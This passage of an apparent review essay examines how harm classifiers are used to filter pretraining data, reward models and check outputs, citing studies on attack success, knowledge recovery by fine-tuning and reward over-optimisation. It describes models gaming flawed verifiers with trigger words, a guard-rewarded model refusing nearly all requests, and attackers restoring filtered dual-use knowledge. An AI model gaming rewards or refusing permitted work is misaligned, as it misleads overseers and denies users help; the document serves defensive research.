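*Safety Pretraining* also replaces flagged text instead of deleting it, but on a much larger scale. Two scorers rate each web document from 0 to 5: a general language model with written instructions, and a small classifier trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers leaned towards false positives, but still found some of the models they tried as scorers too strict. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

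The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the text. Each model then had the same chat and safety training, followed by training on school mathematics problems. Harmless extra training like this often weakens a model's refusals. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

Attack success was 38.8% for a model trained on all the text and 43.8% for one trained only on documents that scored 0. Adding rewritten versions of the documents that scored 1 to 3 lowered it to 33.6%. One rewrite turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst documents, with scores of 4 or 5, became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and attack success fell to 25.1%. Essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

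The scores were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the developer did with flagged documents. That choice also affects how much harm a false positive does. Deletion removes the sunglasses article from the corpus, while rewriting keeps most of its content, so a developer who rewrites can use a lower threshold.

According to the paper, deletion gave a bad result because the model never saw unsafe material and so never learned to respond to it. This fits what Xu and colleagues expected, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Each later step also added new text, some of it direct practice in refusing, so the gains don't come from the classifier alone. The experiment measured attack success, which shows whether a model will help, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured whether a filtered model knew the dangerous material at all.

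The researchers also inserted a special marker at random points in flagged documents, with the insertions equal to 5% of the text's length. The model learned to predict this marker near harmful content, so the researchers could steer the finished model without running the classifier. A method called Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes, and at each step discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow. It has no fixed threshold and discards half the candidates whether or not the request is harmful. This does little damage as long as the other half contains a good answer.

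The full recipe reduced attack success to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during the later chat training. This difference is the study's most direct evidence that placement matters, but it appeared only after the mathematics training. Immediately after safety training, all the main versions had attack success near zero, so a test at that point would have shown little difference between them.

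Average scores on general benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. These averages might not show lost knowledge, because models this small score close to chance on some of the tests, such as 27% to 29% on MMLU, a four-choice exam. Over-refusal did not increase on a separate test of 300 harmless but alarming-sounding requests, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

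### One guard as a reward and as a live check

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest comparison between training with a classifier and running it live. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, labels a prompt or answer safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers used it in both ways to make Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, safer, and tested the results on the same prompts.

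The guard first served as a reward. In the simplest version, an answer received 1 if the guard labelled both the answer and the model's preceding reasoning safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version added a model that scored helpfulness. An unsafe answer scored at most −10, a refusal at most −5, and anything else kept its helpfulness score.

The live check uses a streaming version of the guard that labels each token as the model writes it. To avoid false alarms, it flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. The system then goes back a short way, prompts the model to reconsider and lets it try again, up to five times. The table gives results with the model's optional reasoning mode turned off. Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen model, and WildGuard, another group's classifier, judge the safety of the answers.

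| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard as the only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard and helpfulness as reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Live check, no retraining | 85.7% | 95.7% | not reported |

With the guard as the only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least about 135 of the harmless ones. This could have happened even if the guard made no mistakes, because a refusal is safe and the reward didn't penalize it. Changing the guard's threshold would not have fixed this, but the helpfulness score and the penalty for refusing did.

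The better reward and the live check performed almost equally well, but with reasoning switched on, the reward led to 83.4% safe answers and the live check to 72.0%, as judged by Qwen3-235B. Reasoning text is harder to check live because it is long and informal. In a separate test on such text, the guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time. Each live check also made the user wait for an average of about 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it.

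Several other differences complicate the comparison. The streaming guard is a separate model, trained partly on the first guard's judgments and about two points less accurate on average. The retries include an instruction to reflect, which may help by itself. Training with the reward also used prompts from WildJailbreak, which supplied the test prompts. The simple reward counted controversial answers as failures, but the report doesn't say whether the second reward did too, so the guard may have been more lenient there.

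### How to read a borderline text

The controversial label lets an operator choose between a strict setting, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose one, which treats them as safe. To create the label, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, which made some more permissive than others. They labeled a text controversial when these classifiers disagreed about it, so the label in effect covers the texts between two thresholds.

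The choice between the strict and loose readings mattered much more for prompts than for answers. On the Aegis prompt set, the 4B guard had an F1 score of 90.8 with the strict reading and 76.3 with the loose one. On OpenAI's moderation set, the loose reading scored higher, with 80.7 against 68.3. The two readings differed by more than 12 points on three of the seven English prompt sets, but never by more than 5.3 points on the seven answer sets.

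The researchers suggest that the prompt sets reflect two policies. One allows borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, and the other blocks them before they reach the model. If so, the right label for a prompt depends on what happens after it, as the theory predicts. Labeling the model's answer takes less guesswork. However, these scores only measure how well the guard agrees with other people's labels, not harm to anyone.

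An operator also has to pick one reading in advance, but the report's average of 89.3 for the 4B guard on English prompts uses the better reading for each test set. With either reading fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, which the report ranks below the 4B guard.

None of the four studies ran one classifier at the same threshold in every placement and measured both error rates in each, so they can't show how much the threshold should change when the classifier moves. They do show that the threshold is sometimes a minor part of the decision. With the scores unchanged, rewriting worked better than deletion, and a penalty on refusals made a useless model usable.

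### Marking the test with the same classifier

All these comparisons depend on who or what grades the answers. Xu and colleagues pointed out that if a chatbot checks its replies with a classifier, and researchers then grade it with the same classifier, the chatbot will look perfect because the check has already removed every reply the classifier would flag. Grading with a different classifier only partly solves the problem, because the result depends on how similar the two classifiers are. For their live systems, they recommended relying on human ratings alone.

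When a classifier has filtered only the training data, its score is still somewhat useful. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, average human toxicity ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, so Perspective still gave a fair idea of which system was less toxic. However, its individual flags became much less reliable. After strong filtering, human raters considered most of the texts that scored above 0.75 harmless. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unfiltered model to 30.2% for the most strictly filtered one.

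Base rates alone could cause much of this, because filtering makes toxic text rarer. Perspective may also have become a worse test of models it had helped to shape. Its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30 under the strictest data filter, while the BERT classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But when the BERT classifier filtered outputs, its correlation was 0.62, and Perspective's fell to 0.35. With about 300 texts per system, the pattern is too uneven to settle the question.

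Because reinforcement learning can reward a classifier's mistakes, Zhao and colleagues did not use Qwen3Guard to evaluate the models they had trained with it. They used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B instead. For the model trained for both safety and helpfulness, WildGuard rated 1.9% of answers unsafe and Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe, about seven times as many. For the original model, Qwen3-235B's rate was only about 1.5 times WildGuard's. One possible reason is that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard miss the same kinds of unsafe answer, so training removed mainly the answers that both could detect. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent of Qwen3Guard, since an earlier version helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Human ratings would have helped show which judge was more accurate.

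The same dependence matters when a classifier stays on as a live filter after training. Ball and Haupt designed their Boundary Guidance method for this situation. The dependence can also enter a study through the labels, as in *Safety Pretraining*, where GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings behind the filter and later judged whether the finished models refused too much.

Such overlaps are easy to miss with published classifiers, because one team can use a classifier as a training reward while another uses it as a test. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical AI models, uses the 8B version of Qwen3Guard to judge general safety, which is reasonable for models that have never trained against it. The version of Qwen3-4B that learned to refuse almost everything would probably get a nearly perfect score, because Qwen3Guard counts a refusal as safe. Anyone who has trained a model with Qwen3Guard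 therefore needs a different judge for the final test and a separate count of refusals on harmless prompts.

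## Experiments on filtering pretraining data

Researchers who filter out dangerous knowledge can avoid some of these grading problems, because they can test what a model knows with fixed-answer questions instead of a second classifier. They usually use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing.

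### A filter that deletes too much on purpose

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP to test models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed an "annealing" stage, which contained more scientific papers and practice questions than the web text before it.

The blocklist in their cascade has 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small model suited to sorting text. The researchers leaned towards false positives throughout. Their strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the blocklist flags, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it keeps flagged documents that the classifier marks as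 harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Most of the documents the blocklist flagged were harmless. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as relevant to biological threats. If that share holds for the whole corpus, the strong filter deleted about 7.5% of all harmless documents.

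On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but it may miss more on the open web. Most of the relevant test documents were research papers or rewritten versions of them, and the blocklist's terms came from papers in the same collection. The others were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not have missed them.

The classifier's threshold was 0.0105. If its scores were true probabilities, the threshold rule would make this the right value for someone who considers a miss about 94 times as bad as a false positive. The researchers settled on this value, which deleted about 5% of the annealing documents, without deriving it from costs. A threshold of 0.5 deleted about 2%. The classifier reads long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, so a long harmless document has more chances to trigger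 a false positive.

O'Brien and colleagues tried every combination of the two filters. In the table, the dual-use biology score is the average of two versions of the WMDP exam, and the general score is the average of four other tests, including MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Dual-use biology | General average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
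| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 29.9% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 31.0% | 56.2% | 43.2% |

Using the blocklist alone in both stages reduced dual-use knowledge the most, removing two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and lowered the general average by only half a point. But the other filters did nearly as well on dual-use biology, so there was little benefit from accepting the extra false positives. These may also have harmed general ability more than the average suggests, because the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. Small differences in the table aren't reliable, since one of the general tests varied by seven points between models for no obvious reason.

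Always picking the longest option in the original biology questions gets 46% right. To make the multiple-choice version of the exam a better test of knowledge, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. However, they built the filter using papers from a collection that includes sources for the exam questions, so the filter matched the exam unusually well. A developer who can't list the dangerous knowledge in advance should expect a smaller effect.

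### What an attacker can put back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted recovering dual-use knowledge throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of dual-use papers. The best methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One of these, Circuit Breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect, but this did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dual-use biology.

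The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could cheaply run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and exams.

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each abstract along with its question. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. Kyle O'Brien, the study's joint first author, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

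In other experiments, models regained filtered knowledge much faster. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with up to about one billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Adding a training signal that worked against learning medicine raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, still 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a similar test of Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences whose training data excluded viruses that infect humans. After fine-tuning on a small set of related viruses, the model rapidly generalised to the excluded ones.

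These results don't directly contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as the model learns the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning many facts. An exam on specific facts is harder to pass. Evo2-7B learns from genetic sequences instead of prose, and related viruses share much of their sequence. Still, the 10,000-step result covers only one kind of model and one exam, so it doesn't establish a general level of resistance.

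### Deleting words instead of pages

Filtering whole documents wastes a lot of text. A news article about farming may have one sentence on a disease, and a document filter must keep that sentence or delete the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) scored each token instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

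The experiments used two methods for flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model still gets the tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which takes out more information but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

One experiment compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data. The thresholds were set so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the model trained on token-filtered data was better at predicting biology text. A developer who switches to token filtering can therefore catch as much medical text with fewer false positives. The document classifier had a higher F1 on its own test, 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier, but it could only keep or delete whole pages.

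The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably partly extrapolated, because the smallest model in the series would have used roughly 1/900 of the largest one's compute. Prediction improves slowly as compute grows, so a 7,000-fold difference in compute doesn't mean a 7,000-fold difference in knowledge.

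On two sets of questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The filtered models often answered ordinary health questions with fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A model like this is less useful to someone planning harm, but it can also mislead an ordinary user who doesn't know that its developer removed the subject from the training data.

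### Choosing a threshold with imperfect labels

A filter's effectiveness depends heavily on the quality of its classifier. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their best classifier's decisions at random before training. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high.

They recommend that a developer with a poor classifier lower the threshold until it catches nearly all the unwanted text, even though this also deletes a lot of good text. A large model can still learn the wanted subjects from the good text that remains, but has too little unwanted text to learn from. In their test, filters that removed more tokens gave a better balance between medical and other text as the models grew, but made models of any given size worse at everything.

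That test used different thresholds on their best classifier, so it shows what happens when a good classifier becomes stricter. It doesn't establish that a poor classifier would work equally well at a low threshold, though that is a reasonable guess. The advice also assumes that the developer can afford a larger model to make up for the lost text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters that remove low-quality text, found that using no filter can be best when a developer has plenty of compute but limited data. In that situation, each false positive removes text that a large model could have used.

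Another way to cope with poor labels is to train a better classifier on them. Rathi and Radford used a small, weak classifier to label text and then trained a larger one on those labels. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one, but larger document classifiers trained this way were worse than the small ones. Token classifiers also did almost as well when their training labels covered whole sentences or documents, so a developer doesn't need someone to label every word.

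Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that a classifier with a good test score can still make a poor filter. They tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second stage after the small classifier. The model trained on this filtered text had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text.

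The second stage of a cascade can only reduce what gets deleted, so Sonnet, as the second stage, may have let through the documents that mattered most. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from their test documents, which language models wrote by answering exam questions. They also think the definition of harm may be too subtle to explain in instructions, whereas the small classifier could learn it from examples.

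Chen and colleagues therefore used the small classifier alone and compared several thresholds. At 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it relative to chance, which the unfiltered model beat by only 8.7 points. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or natural science at that threshold. An overly aggressive filter mainly damaged knowledge of chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. Raising the threshold to protect these subjects would leave more knowledge of weapons in the model.

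A threshold of 0.939 isn't necessarily more lenient than the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used, because different classifiers distribute their scores differently. Even thresholds on the same classifier can be hard to compare. Only 0.6% of Welbl and colleagues' web documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, but *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) removed 24% of a similar web corpus by deleting documents that scored above 0.5. The share of text removed and the effect on a trained model are better guides to a filter's strictness than its threshold.

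### Whether a model needs to see harmful text

So far, the damage from filtering has come from deleting harmless text by mistake. Some experiments on toxic language suggest that correctly deleting toxic text can also harm the model, because it no longer learns to recognise such text.

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text filtered at five Perspective thresholds. At 0.95, the filter kept 98% of the documents and the models' average score on question-answering tests barely changed. At 0.7 it kept 86% and the score fell by 1.2%, and at 0.3 it kept 61% and the score fell by 2.7%. Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that identified toxicity best were trained on text from an inverse filter, which deleted the least toxic 8% of documents.

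Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have done worse simply because they had less text. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a separate quality filter slightly improved the average score despite deleting more than half of the documents. The toxicity filter also deleted some particularly good writing. Books in one of the study's collections scored high on both toxicity and quality, since well-edited novels often contain swearing and sex.

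A model that is worse at identifying toxicity isn't necessarily harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested correction directly. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, with the posts making up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups.

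| Correction after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering interferes less with its other abilities. In support of this, weak steering made the 4chan model much less toxic and barely affected its general ability to predict text. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but harmed the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan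 posts rose above 10%.

The study's evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance. Li and colleagues also added a large amount of text from one very toxic forum rather than running a harm classifier over ordinary web text, so their 10% can't be converted into a classifier threshold.

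Rathi and Radford seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but only one of their filters made refusal training work better. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned the distinction.

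In the published version of their study, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the type of harm explains the disagreement. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request is a tendency that requires no precise information, and a model can pick it up from all kinds of text. Making a particular virus more infectious requires facts that probably appear in only a few documents. Filtering can remove those facts, but a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*, which targeted harmful content in general, and found that it was not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model.

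An experiment with image generators fits this account. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained models on images after a filter had removed all the unsafe ones, and the models still produced some unsafe images. Stricter filters did not eliminate these. Fine-tuning on only safe images then increased the share of unsafe outputs.

Rathi and Radford give a related explanation for their own results. After token removal, medical words are unfamiliar to the model, so it can learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains unfamiliar words. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse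 questions about one disease and answer questions about another.

The type of harm can't be the whole explanation, however. Rathi and Radford removed the same subject in three ways, and the same refusal training then produced three different results. Deleting whole documents worked badly even though the target was knowledge, so the unit of deletion matters too. O'Brien and colleagues' main results can't settle the question, because their models had no chatbot training and were tested on what they knew, not on whether they would refuse. Evo2-7B also quickly recovered knowledge that its developers had filtered out.

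A fair test would remove toxic text and dangerous knowledge from the same corpus, using both token and document filters, and then give all the models the same safety training. None of these studies did this. The current evidence suggests that the distinction between propensities and knowledge is a useful guide for choosing a filter, but nobody has isolated it as the cause.

If Li and colleagues are right about toxicity, the threshold rule also needs to change, because it assumes that deleting a harmful document has no downside. If a model needs some toxic text to learn what to avoid, even a perfect classifier could delete too much, and raising or lowering its threshold would only change which toxic documents the model sees. The developer would have to choose how much toxic text to keep, or else rewrite or label it.

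### Why mistakes are slow to appear and expensive to undo

A developer can filter documents quickly but must train a model to find out whether the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering used less than 1% of their training compute. Each of their models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Their models were small by commercial standards, so testing several filtering thresholds on a leading company's model would cost far more.

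Tests on small models are cheaper but can fail to show the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models knew too little medicine for an exam to show whether filtering had helped. Even models with 1.8 billion parameters did badly on the exams after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to a more educational collection. A developer can instead measure how well small models predict text on the unwanted subject, but this is only a rough guide to what a large model can do.

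The effect of missing a harmful document may also change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter lets through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether such skills could emerge from text that is harmless on its own. If so, a model could develop them even if the developer removed every dangerous document. People who plant harmful text in a web corpus can also design it to pass a filter, and its effects may not appear until long after training.

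False positives can stay hidden for a different reason. A broad exam such as MMLU may have only a few questions on the subject that lost the most text, so the average score hardly changes. Chen and colleagues noticed the damage to chemistry and biology because they tested these subjects separately. A user who gets a poor answer about a rare disease can't tell whether a filter deleted the relevant pages or the model was never good at the subject. Outside researchers have little information either, because the documents that companies publish about their models often omit how much data they filtered, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

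Once a developer discovers a false positive, more training can restore the missing knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. Rathi and Radford argue that this would be fairly efficient, and that a company could offer trusted users a version with the knowledge restored. *DETER*'s result suggests that restoring some of the knowledge could take very little text. But if a developer can restore filtered knowledge with little training, an attacker who has the weights can do the same.

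Correcting a miss is harder. Rathi and Radford tried RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model, on unfiltered models of several sizes. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted that text as well as the original unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. RMU also lost its effect faster than any of the filters as the models grew.

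This difference supports a low threshold for removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. Other people can add missing biology to a published model, but nobody can recall the copies if the filter missed something dangerous. A company that keeps its weights private can also check prompts and answers, so it can delete less of the training data.

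## Experiments on using the classifier as a training reward

A developer who leaves some dangerous text in the corpus can still train the model not to act on it. When a harm classifier supplies part of the reward, its mistakes also affect what the model learns to do. The damage depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the model can learn to repeat or avoid them.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

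*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

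Suppose a prompt asks how a hospital laboratory grows bacteria, and the reward is 1 minus the harm score. The model writes three useful answers and one refusal. The classifier wrongly gives each useful answer a harm score of 0.4 and gives the refusal 0, so the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The refusal is 0.3 above the average of 0.7, so training makes refusing more likely. If the classifier had given all four answers 0.4, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from this prompt. A classifier error therefore affects training when it changes the relative rewards of answers to the same prompt.

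Random errors mostly cancel out over many prompts. If the classifier simply passes or fails each answer, a harmless answer earns more than a harmful one, on average, by

J = 1 − false positive rate − miss rate.

The example detector, with both error rates at 6.7%, has a J of 0.87. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, training with any J above 0 eventually reaches the same result as training with perfect rewards, but more slowly. The model being trained learns nothing if J is 0 and gets worse if J is below 0. They found a similar pattern when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards.

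Both error rates count equally in J. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also tested random errors on programming tasks. The best score was 0.896 when the rewards rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.878 when they rejected 5% of the correct programs and accepted half of the wrong ones. Most of the figures come from single runs, and the paper warns against concluding that one type of error is generally worse.

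### Mistakes that the model can learn to repeat

Real classifiers tend to misjudge particular subjects or ways of writing, rather than erring at random, and a model can learn which ones they misjudge. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on arithmetic, where they could always compute the right answer. They deliberately added flaws to a verifier, a program that checks answers, and used it to train two models. Verifier researchers call a wrongly accepted answer a false positive, but it corresponds to a harm classifier's miss.

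In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), one flawed verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number. Another accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and the model began its answers with that word but still mostly did the sum correctly. Accuracy was 0.6% with the "python" verifier and 64.3% with the "Certainly" verifier, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

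Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less damage. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Error rates at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-directional verifier made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. For the trigger words and phrases, the outcome depended on how often the model already used them and whether they tended to accompany correct answers.

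Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and reached a similar conclusion. In one study, a language model judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and by the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence may not apply equally to harm classifiers.

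The finding about misses probably does apply. If a classifier fails to recognise dangerous instructions written as a story, and the model occasionally writes them that way, training will make such stories more common and so raise the miss rate.

False positives may be worse for a harm classifier than for an arithmetic verifier, because a model can get a good harm score by refusing. A model whose correct sums are rejected still has to find another way to present a correct sum. But if a classifier rejects harmless microbiology answers, the model may learn to refuse all microbiology questions, including those whose answers the classifier would have judged correctly. Even an accurate classifier can encourage refusals if nothing else in the reward favours useful answers. That is how training with Qwen3Guard produced a model that refused almost everything.

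Developers therefore usually include harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) used scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that rates text for several kinds of harm. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the answer's highest harm score. On harmless prompts, a reward model and a language model scored the answer's helpfulness. *SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards the model for recognising that a prompt is harmless and answering consistently with that judgment.

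These safeguards can't fully separate the two kinds of prompt, because the same weights produce every answer. Kim and Kumar also wanted their model to consider unsafe interpretations in its reasoning before giving a safe answer, so they rewarded some harmful reasoning on harmful prompts. In their first version, a single reward covered both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning became more harmful than they intended, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They got better results by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately.

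### When a higher reward means a worse answer

The longer a model trains against an imperfect reward, the more it can exploit the reward's errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which increasing the measured reward reduces the true reward. An early and influential experiment measured this with a reward for general answer quality instead of harm.

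In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then trained a language model to get high scores from a proxy. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

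They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same texts. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score was approximately

R = d(α − β ln d).

The values of α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at about 2.7 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4. Halving β would move the peak to about 20, so a better proxy can allow much more training before the score starts to fall. In the experiment, larger proxies and more training data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

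Developers often reduce the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore limit the damage from a classifier's errors, but the developer still needs another measure of quality to know when to stop training.

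### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI researchers tried to make a safety reward more precise by asking many small questions instead of one large one. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model estimate the probability that statements about an answer were true, such as that it refuses, apologises or criticises the user. The total reward was

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

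R_helpful came from a model trained on human judgments of helpfulness. Each φ was a probability based on the statements, and each w was its weight. For every practice prompt, the researchers generated four answers of different quality. They chose weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly. A refusal could raise the reward on a dangerous prompt and lower it on a harmless one.

They compared this method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training on helpfulness data plus people's rankings of answers to safety-related prompts. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

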